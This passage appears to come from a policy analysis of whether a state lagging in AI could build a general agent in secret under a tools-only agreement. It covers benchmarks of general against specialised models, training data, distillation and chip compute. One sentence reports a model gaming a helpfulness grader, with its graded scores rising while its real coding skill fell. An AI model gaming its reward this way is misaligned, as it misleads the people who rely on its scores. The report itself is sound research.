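| o1-ioi with its full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Extra training on programming raised o1-ioi's rating by 134 points, and a hand-designed method for selecting which programs to submit added another 407, so most of the benefit of specialising came from engineering around the model. The model could already write many of the right programs but was bad at picking them out. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14 at the IOI. By contrast, o3 often checked its own work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast program it was going to submit. This check was part of what OpenAI's engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi.

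The comparison wasn't controlled, because OpenAI used much more compute to train o3 and ran it on the IOI problems after the contest, using a version trained on more recent data. OpenAI says that this data ends before the contest and that a search found no leaked problems. Still, the result suggests that a state shouldn't count on hand-built methods to protect its lead for long, because a general model with enough training can learn equivalents.

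Specialised training still helps when the starting point is a general model. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of NVIDIA's general models on solutions to 22,000 contest problems. This raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 points to 280. Reinforcement learning raised it to 291, and a procedure that revises programs using the scores of earlier submissions raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. A version of the larger model adapted for the 2026 contest then scored 535.4 on the new problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human, in an unofficial run under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions.

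The larger, stronger base model gained less from the contest data, though it also received lighter training. On single attempts, its share of the 2025 points rose from 45.5 to 50.7 percent, while the smaller model's rose from 21.7 to 46.7 percent. GLM-5.2, a general model, scored 66.0 percent on single attempts, well above both contest specialists.

The specialised data in this case offer little protection against competitors. Ficek and colleagues collected problems from two decades of contests and from online programming platforms, and had the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash write the solutions. Another developer with a comparable base model could repeat most of this work, so the advantage lasts about as long as it takes to do that.

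AI for mathematics moved from specialised to general systems within a year. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by attempting proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

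In July 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 points, enough for gold, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits. The comparison with AlphaProof is inexact because AlphaProof attempted different problems. Google DeepMind had also given its model extra practice on mathematical solutions, so the label "general" doesn't fit perfectly. AlphaProof had one advantage over the general models, since any proof that Lean accepts is guaranteed to be correct, whereas people had to grade the proofs written in prose.

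AlphaProof itself depended on a general model. Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training. The training material was mostly machine-made, so a rival with a good language model and enough chips could produce similar material.

### Proteins and weather

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes proteins that the company's general models designed by reasoning and writing code. Protein design ought to favour specialised models, because proteins are chains of amino acids folded into three-dimensional shapes that are hard to capture in prose.

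In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins to bind to chosen spots on five human proteins. A partner company made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9 percent) showed evidence of binding. Of those 35 hits, 18 were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*).

The 10.9 percent success rate is for a pipeline that combined GPT-6.2, a general model, with three specialised models. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, SolubleMPNN then chose the amino acids, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 screened the candidates before anyone made them.

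The Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网科技, 2026) compares GPT-6's experimental success rate in protein design with the 19 percent in the original 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The RFdiffusion team tested 95 designs for each of its five targets, which overlapped only partly with OpenAI's. OpenAI accepts that its rate is lower but notes that such figures depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen designs beforehand and on what they count as binding. RFdiffusion is also an older model. Pacesa and colleagues (2025) reported success rates between 10 and 100 percent, depending on the target, for BindCraft, a newer specialised method.

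Results on other protein tasks vary widely:

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing binders, share that bound in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialist help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, 2023) |
| Designing a protein around a required feature, computer test | 43.7% (latest internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
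| Predicting a whole structure from its sequence (1.0 is a perfect match) | 0.38 (best internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the test of designing around a required feature. OpenAI cautions that some of the model's scores on computer tests may be inflated, because the structures in those tests were public and it may have memorised them. Even so, the general model looks competitive at parts of protein design, though very poor at predicting whole structures. This is probably because designers can describe many of their choices in words or code, such as how many coils a protein should have and which part should touch the target. Nobody works out how a long chain will fold by verbal reasoning, so text contains few examples to learn from.

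The model did better when it started from a known structure and only had to write a new sequence for it. According to Faisal, 85 percent of its designs for the protein MDM2 bound their target, as did 62 percent of those for VEGF-A. These results are impressive for a general model, but binding is an early step towards a medicine, and OpenAI has not published data on potency or toxicity.

Weather is another field where a specialised system has a strong record. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. These comparisons are with other forecasting systems, so they don't measure how far a general language model falls short. Still, forecasting starts from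 winds, temperatures and pressures at a vast number of points, and a text model is poorly suited to that kind of data.

Specialised models lead in protein structure prediction and hurricane forecasting because their designs fit the data, not because the data is secret. Protein databases are public, and weather agencies publish decades of past observations. A lagging state can train a good structure predictor or hurricane model if it has the specialists and the chips, or use one that somebody else has released.

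The protein experiment also shows that a general agent may have little need to outperform specialised tools, because it can run them as a biologist does. The lagging state's agent could call any specialised tool that anyone can download, including SolubleMPNN and Boltz-2. The leader's agent could also call the tools the leader keeps to itself. Purpose-built tools therefore retain some value in a contest over agents, because they make the finished agent more useful, though they do little to help build it.

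### Data that still protect a lead

Specialised data give a lasting advantage only if a general model can't learn the same things from public material and a rival can't collect or generate equivalent data. Medical literature meets neither condition, and protein structures don't meet the second. The strongest evidence that some data meet both comes from private patient records at the same hospital system that supplied the questions for the medical comparison.

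Jiang and colleagues, in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), trained small language models on a mixture of internet text and NYU Langone's patient notes, then tested them on tasks such as predicting which patients will return within 30 days and which claims insurers will refuse. After further training for these tasks, a model with one billion weights beat general models up to 70 times larger that had received the same further training. Vishwanath and colleagues cite this as a view opposed to their own. The two results are broadly compatible, because published literature helps a model answer a doctor's question but contains little about how one hospital's patients and insurers behave. The study used general models available in 2025, and larger ones might narrow the gap.

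Private records protect a company's lead better than a state's. A start-up can't obtain NYU Langone's files, but a lagging state has its own hospitals, factories and roads, and its government may be able to order their owners to share data. A populous state could gather more patient records than the leader holds. Those records would describe a different population and health system, but that matters less if the state wants tools for use at home.

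Data from secret physical measurements are much harder to replace. The table sorts the main kinds of data by these two conditions. The last row is an inference from how such data arise, because nobody has published a test of a general model against a secret military system.

| Kind of data | Examples | Can a general model learn it from public text? | Can a rival state get equivalent data? | Protection for the leader |
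| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published text | Medical literature, contest problems | Largely | Yes | Very little |
| Published measurements | Protein structures, past weather | Poorly | Yes | Little |
| Private records | Patient notes, driving logs | In part | Often, from its own institutions | Some |
| Secret measurements | Radar and sonar signatures, chip-factory settings, weapons tests | Hardly at all | Only through its own measurements, or by theft | Strong |

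A navy that wants to recognise a rival's submarines by sound has to record them at sea, which can take years. A chipmaker learns which settings work by running wafers through its machines. A general agent could plan the recordings or propose better experiments, and it could simulate some of the missing data. But the simulations would only be as accurate as the measurements they were based on, and the agent would still have to wait for ships to make the recordings and machines to run the experiments.

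This weakens the lagging state's argument for defection, which assumes that a single general agent could do the work of all the leader's tools or build them. That assumption looks sound for tools that work mainly with text and code, and for fields where a computer can check the answers. It is doubtful for tools that depend on secret measurements, including some of the military tools that a lagging state has most reason to fear, so a state could build a general agent first and still be behind in submarine detection for several years.

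The leader's secret data wouldn't necessarily help it to build an agent first. Sonar recordings are valuable for finding submarines but useless for teaching an agent to write software or run a business. A leader can therefore have a tool that no rival can match and still have no advantage in the data that agents learn from.

The comparisons also concern existing models, and most of them measure how well a model answers questions or solves set problems, which is less than a general agent would have to do. The winners mostly came from companies with enormous resources, such as OpenAI and Google. A hospital that prefers GPT-5.2 to its clinical software can buy access to it without knowing how to train a model. But a lagging state that has broken an agreement can't expect the leader to sell it a general agent, so it would have to build its own. Evidence that a finished general model can match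 specialised tools doesn't show that the state could build one.

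## Can a general agent be built from public data?

Published training recipes suggest that a lagging state could collect or generate nearly all the data it needs to train a general agent. Text is easier to get than realistic practice tasks with reliable grading, and a leader's narrow AI tools may help it get those tasks. Most of the evidence comes from Chinese developers, who publish detailed reports on their models. The leading American companies disclose much less, so outsiders can't tell how far their recipes differ from the published ones.

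### Text and code

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1. The company started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text, usually a bit shorter than a word). According to the paper's supplement, that text came entirely from ordinary web pages and e-books. A lagging state can gather similar material with web-crawling software, and copyright is an obstacle only if its own courts enforce it. Some of the pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had written, so DeepSeek's base model may have learned from a rival's models without anyone intending it.

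*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022), from the research group Epoch AI, forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Its 2024 revision estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that the largest training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a training set of 15.5 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of that stock. Developers of closed models may have used far more.

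Moonshot still describes good human text as increasingly scarce, but it gets more out of each document by having a language model rewrite it in different styles and from different perspectives, then checking the meaning against the original. Moonshot tested this on an early version of K2 using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Training with ten passes over the original text gave 23.8 percent, while one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9 percent. Moonshot rewrote each of its large collections at most twice and lists factual errors as an unsolved problem for the method. So far the shortage has changed how developers use text more than it has slowed them down.

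### Learning from answers that a computer can check

DeepSeek trained its base model to reason using about 80,000 questions whose answers a program could check. These were maths problems with known answers, programming problems with tests, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. Many came from exams, contests and public software projects, so a lagging state could assemble a similar set quickly.

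For each question, the model writes a group of attempts. The program gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model gets 4 of 16 attempts at a question right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then reinforces the right attempts, and nobody has to show the model how to reason. But if all 16 attempts fail, each gets an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

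DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with this method alone. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but it mixed English with Chinese and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then added about 600,000 solutions written by an intermediate version of the model and 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation. Human annotators helped edit and check some of this material, but the model produced most of it.

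### What the published costs leave out

DeepSeek prices its training at $2 an hour for each H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The first three rows add up to the widely quoted figure of $294,000, which covers only about 5 percent of the chip time in the table. The last row is DeepSeek's own figure from its V3 report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* arrives at a similar number, 2.66 million hours, for the base training alone.

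Even the full $5.9 million is only what renting chips for the final runs would cost. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the smaller models on which DeepSeek first tried its methods. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, puts the company's total hardware spending over its history well above $500 million and says one of its innovations took a whole team several months. The hardware served many projects, so the $500 million isn't the cost of R1 alone. Outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

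A lagging state could skip some of those experiments because DeepSeek has published what worked, but it probably couldn't skip most of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read everyone else's papers.

### Practice in using tools

R1 was a reasoner and not yet an agent, since it couldn't use even a search engine or a calculator. People seldom write down every click and command they use to finish a job, so ordinary text contains few examples of an agent at work. Moonshot made its own examples for Kimi K2:

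1. It collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and had language models invent over 20,000 more in fields such as financial trading and robot control.
2. It created thousands of agents with different instructions and sets of tools, and gave each one tasks with a marking scheme.
3. Language models played the users, and a simulator imitated the tools, including their failures.
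4. Another model marked each attempt, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for training.

A simulator can behave differently from the real tool, so Moonshot also used real software for programming tasks. It took bug reports and proposed fixes from GitHub and ran the model's code against the projects' own tests. The system it used for this can run more than 10,000 isolated practice environments at once.

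K2 fixed 65.8 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software projects. R1 had fixed 49.2 percent, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, a leading closed model at the time, fixed 72.5 percent. K2 also had a larger base model than R1, so these scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the practice data.

Developers have since automated more of the work. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes software that needs only the name of a field, such as flight booking, to build a working environment with checked tasks. The software maps how tools depend on each other; for example, a booking tool might need a flight number that only the search tool returns. Each task is a path through this map, so it can never call for a tool that doesn't exist. The same developers base other tasks on O\*NET, the US government's database of what people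 do in their jobs. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) goes further, presenting a method that turns ordinary text into examples of multi-step tool use without starting from a list of tools.

None of these methods depends on data that a leader could withhold. A lagging state would need good engineers, plenty of chips and a language model competent enough to simulate the users and grade the attempts.

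### Expert work and records of use

American developers also license archives from publishers and pay experts to write new material. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes an industry in which doctors, scientists and financiers solve problems and write down their reasoning. The companies that organise this work earn billions of dollars. A lagging state would have to pay for such material too, but it has its own experts, and according to the post, there is no reason Chinese experts couldn't supply material of the same quality. Chinese labs mostly use other models' answers because those are far cheaper and easier to obtain.

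Records of use are harder to replace. They show what people ask an assistant to do, which suggestions they accept and where they give up and do the job themselves. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent Chinese labs copy from American models because they lack good data, whereas labs inside large technology companies can draw on data from the parent's other businesses. A lagging state with big internet companies could use their data in the same way. A state without such companies would have to release products and wait for people to use them, which is difficult while hiding a forbidden agent. It might manage with fewer records, since R1 reached a high level by training mainly on exam questions, contest problems and its own solutions.

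### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

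Around the release of R1 in January 2025, OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted coding and tool use, skills that ordinary text has few examples of. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

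SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, adds Anthropic's later accusation that operators linked to Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges. It cautions that nobody has independently verified any of these counts. After several US agencies issued a joint advisory in September, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was common worldwide, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

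People also disagree about how much the copying helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. SCSP notes that test scores can't show how much of the gains came from copying rather than Chinese engineering.

Interconnects estimates that the exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, while the open model Olmo 3 used only about 20 billion tokens of comparable material. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a given broad level of ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy, and the savings look much larger on some tests than on others.

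The student model also has to be large enough to learn the teacher model's abilities. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME. Of the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) disputes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

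Distillation seems to save time and compute without replacing the rest of the work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes it mainly as a warm start. Copied examples get a model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and reinforcement learning then produces the big gains. Interconnects adds that reinforcement learning has to use the model's own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace them. Both sources are commentary by people who use such methods, but R1-Zero supports their view, since DeepSeek says the model learned to reason without any deliberate copying.

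### What would remain under a tools-only agreement

A lagging state can distil a general agent only if a stronger agent exists and the state has access to its outputs. Under a tools-only agreement, states would stop making stronger agents, so distillation, the most direct shortcut, would gradually lose its value. Old agents could still provide a starting point for training. A distilled agent can also surpass the one it learned from if it is trained enough further, but the state would have to do that expensive training itself.

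Rivals might still gain useful skills for their agents from the leader's tools. If the leader's coding assistant is a restricted general model, its answers are good material for training an agent to code, and the alleged campaigns against Claude show how rivals could collect them. The leader could respond by offering its best tools only to customers it trusts. It would lose sales by doing so, and Interconnects doubts that any leading lab will soon stop selling access to its models through APIs, but a government that feared defection might require the restriction.

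Open weights are a bigger gap in the agreement. Moonshot has released both the base version of Kimi K2 and the version it trained to act as an agent, and anyone can download and modify them. A treaty can't recall copies that are already on thousands of computers. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, Chinese developers already build on one another's models this way, with DeepSeek supplying a strong base model and other labs closing much of the remaining distance through post-training.

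In the earlier example of a contest to automate 100 tasks, a good enough free base model would spare both sides the largest cost. The leader would be only 20 cheap adaptations ahead, whichever kind of tools it had, and having its own base model would no longer be worth much.

However, a general agent may need a much stronger base model than any released so far, in which case the lagging state must still train one. If the agreement lets the leader keep improving the base models underlying its restricted tools while nobody releases new weights, the free models will fall further behind each year. A lagging state that relied on them would do better to defect early.

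### Whether the leader's tools yield data for agents

Guo and colleagues conclude that a good base model needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute to become a strong reasoner. A leader in narrow AI tools may have many such questions and ways to check the answers. For example, a company that sells circuit-design software has simulators that predict whether a circuit will work. An agent could propose thousands of designs and learn from the simulation results.

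Public tools for checking a model's answers work well in only some fields. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it couldn't easily judge them, but a developer with a good system for checking formal proofs could have included them. Poor checkers can also do harm. In one DeepSeek experiment, a model's scores from another model that graded helpfulness kept rising while its performance on programming contests got worse. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* identifies the variety of practice environments, their resistance to cheating, and grading errors as the bottlenecks in this kind of training. Each developer has to build its own environments and graders.

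The expert corrections that some tools collect could also help to train a general agent. When a programmer rejects a coding assistant's change, explains the problem and accepts the third attempt, an agent could learn from the record how to recover from a mistake. A program that predicts protein structures leaves no such record because it performs a single step, but it could still check an agent's work in a practice environment for protein design. Nobody has published a measurement of how much such tools would help.

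Synthetic environments should reduce the leader's advantage, but they may not remove it. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) models this kind of change. If *f*(*d*) is a system's performance with an amount *d* of data, simulated data can have the same effect as adding an amount *c* to everyone's data, which raises performance to *f*(*d* + *c*). Once each extra example improves performance less than the one before, the actor with less data gains more from the addition. But if a product is useless below some level of performance, the addition may lift only the actor with more data above that level.

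Agents may well have such a threshold, because their errors compound. In Aguirre's example of a twenty-step task, raising each step's success rate from 97 to 99 percent would increase the chance of finishing from about half to about 82 percent (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). If the leader's simulators and checkers provide those two extra percentage points, its agent could run a factory's purchasing on its own while the rival's agent still needs someone watching it.

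The lagging state can make up some of that difference by computing more. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) discusses computing power as a substitute for data, and much of the training of R1 and K2 fits that description, because it used chips to generate attempts at maths problems, rewritten documents and simulated customers. A state can therefore make much of the data it lacks if it has enough chips, but if it is short of them it will struggle to use even public data.

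## How much of the leader's computing power carries over?

Most of the leader's chips would carry over to agents, because the same chips can train both protein models and language models. Both kinds of training consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. But a state can lead in tools while owning few chips, and it would then have little computing power to carry over.

### Where chips are not interchangeable

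Some chips are designed for inference, which means running a finished model, and are poor at training new ones. They would still help a state build an agent, because much of the reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an agent is inference, in which the model attempts tasks. The finished agent also needs chips to run on. Raw speed is a poor guide to how many agents a set of chips can run, because memory and communication between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute.

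The links between chips are a more serious limit. During training, each group of chips computes adjustments to the model's weights from its own share of the data, and the groups usually combine their adjustments before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, each set of adjustments is about two terabytes. Sending that over a 10-gigabit connection takes almost half an hour, and a training run has many thousands of steps. A leader whose chips were spread across hospitals, universities and factories, fifty in each place, would struggle to train a large base model on them, although methods that combine adjustments less often would help.

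An agreement could deliberately limit the links between chips. Sastry and colleagues list such physical limits as one way to enforce a cap on compute. Chips built to that rule could train small tools but would be very slow at training a large general model.

Many of the leader's chips would also be busy serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion people, so it could double its research capacity by cutting them all off. A government that discovered a rival's secret general agent might order a company to cut off nearly all its users. That would be harder if hospitals and banks depended on the tools.

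The government could also find computing power outside the AI developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. Cloud customers and other AI applications use much of the rest.

### How little compute a tool can take

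DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of its own chips for about eleven days. Even at full theoretical speed, those cores would have done fewer than 10^22 operations. ESM3, a much larger protein model, took 10^24 operations, according to its developer, EvolutionaryScale. The largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's general model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate.

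| Model | Kind | Operations used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 | Purpose-built tool | Under 10^22 |
| ESM3 | Purpose-built tool | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General base model | About 3 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 | General model | About 5 × 10^26 |

The DeepSeek figure comes from multiplying the 14.8 trillion tokens in its training text by the 37 billion weights it uses for each token and the usual six operations per weight per token. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as training ESM3 and at least 50,000 times as much as training AlphaFold 2.

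ESM3 is near the top of the range for biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them from universities. The available compute figures range from 10^17 operations, which one H100 can do in a few minutes, to 10^24. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit these models more than compute does. However, it has compute figures for only a small share of the models and limited knowledge of what drug companies build in-house. Military tools could also be larger.

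The difference in scale seems to be growing. According to Epoch AI, the compute used by the largest specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold, has recently grown about 2.2-fold a year, though this estimate is very uncertain. The compute used by leading language models has grown about fivefold a year.

A state could therefore lead the world in protein design with far fewer chips than one American AI company uses. A lead in restricted general models is better evidence of computing power, because somebody had to train the base model, though the state may have downloaded one released by a developer in another country. In the table, ESM3 took about a third as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so a lagging state that can train the largest biology tools is not far from being able to train a base model of the 2024 generation.

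### The imbalance in 2026

The United States, usually described as the leader, has far more compute than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 machines and puts the American share of their total performance at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent. The gap in production of new chips is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips and American companies also use Google's, so this is not an estimate of the ratio between the two countries' compute.

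China lacks chips more than it lacks buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They found only two other Chinese sites that seemed likely to match or slightly exceed the campus's computing power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world,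 has about 14 times as much.

Horinger could still train a very large model. Suppose its chips deliver 40 percent of their theoretical speed at 16-bit precision, which is probably generous for Huawei hardware:

- A run the size of ESM3's would take about nine hours.
- A run the size of Grok 4's would take about six months. Colossus 2 could do it in 13 days.

So China has enough chips for a training run as large as the largest known one. The experiments needed to develop the model are a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024 went to the final training runs for models it released. If a Grok 4-sized model needed experiments in the same proportion, the whole project would occupy Horinger for about five years. Published methods would let a developer skip some of the experiments.

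Chinese chips are also less interchangeable than American ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. Chinese developers can train on domestic chips, but at a higher cost. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to its use of Huawei hardware. However, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, domestic chips are already good enough to train a base model about the size of Kimi K2.

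### Renting chips abroad

Until 19 November 2026, Chinese developers could get round American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect that day restricts this. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing limits on chip shipments.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has just under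 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, and data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

A developer just under the threshold could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training in about five months, based on the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported. It would have far too little computing power for a training run like Grok 4's.

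Early reports suggest that the loss matters. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but one person familiar with the matter said the new rule could delay it into 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the companies making them want the rule dropped.

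China's own chip production will improve, but it probably won't close the gap soon. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

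### Why has tenfold compute bought so little time?

The American lead in AI models is smaller than the country's advantage in computing power would suggest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University, makes this point against people who want to drop safety rules in order to win a race. It puts American AI computing capacity at about ten times China's, and private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Yet on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024.

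These scores exaggerate the convergence. By the end of 2024 the best models were close to the highest scores anyone could expect on MMLU, so the gap had to shrink even if one side was still well ahead on harder work. Percentages also don't show how many months separate the two countries. A more useful figure is the gap of about seven months that Finke assumes in his analysis of a cap on training compute. The advantage is real but short, roughly as Abiri claims.

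How much the leader's chips would help it build general agents depends a lot on why the gap is short. If compute has little effect on ability, the chips will help little. But if Chinese developers have kept up by copying, the chips could help much more once there is nothing to copy.

A third explanation is that developers keep finding methods that get the same ability from less compute. Abiri cites a fall in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, which is about threefold a year. At that rate, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a given ability about 2.1 years after the leader (3^2.1 ≈ 10). In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, which gives a delay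 of 2.2 years. The estimate only covers models up to 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

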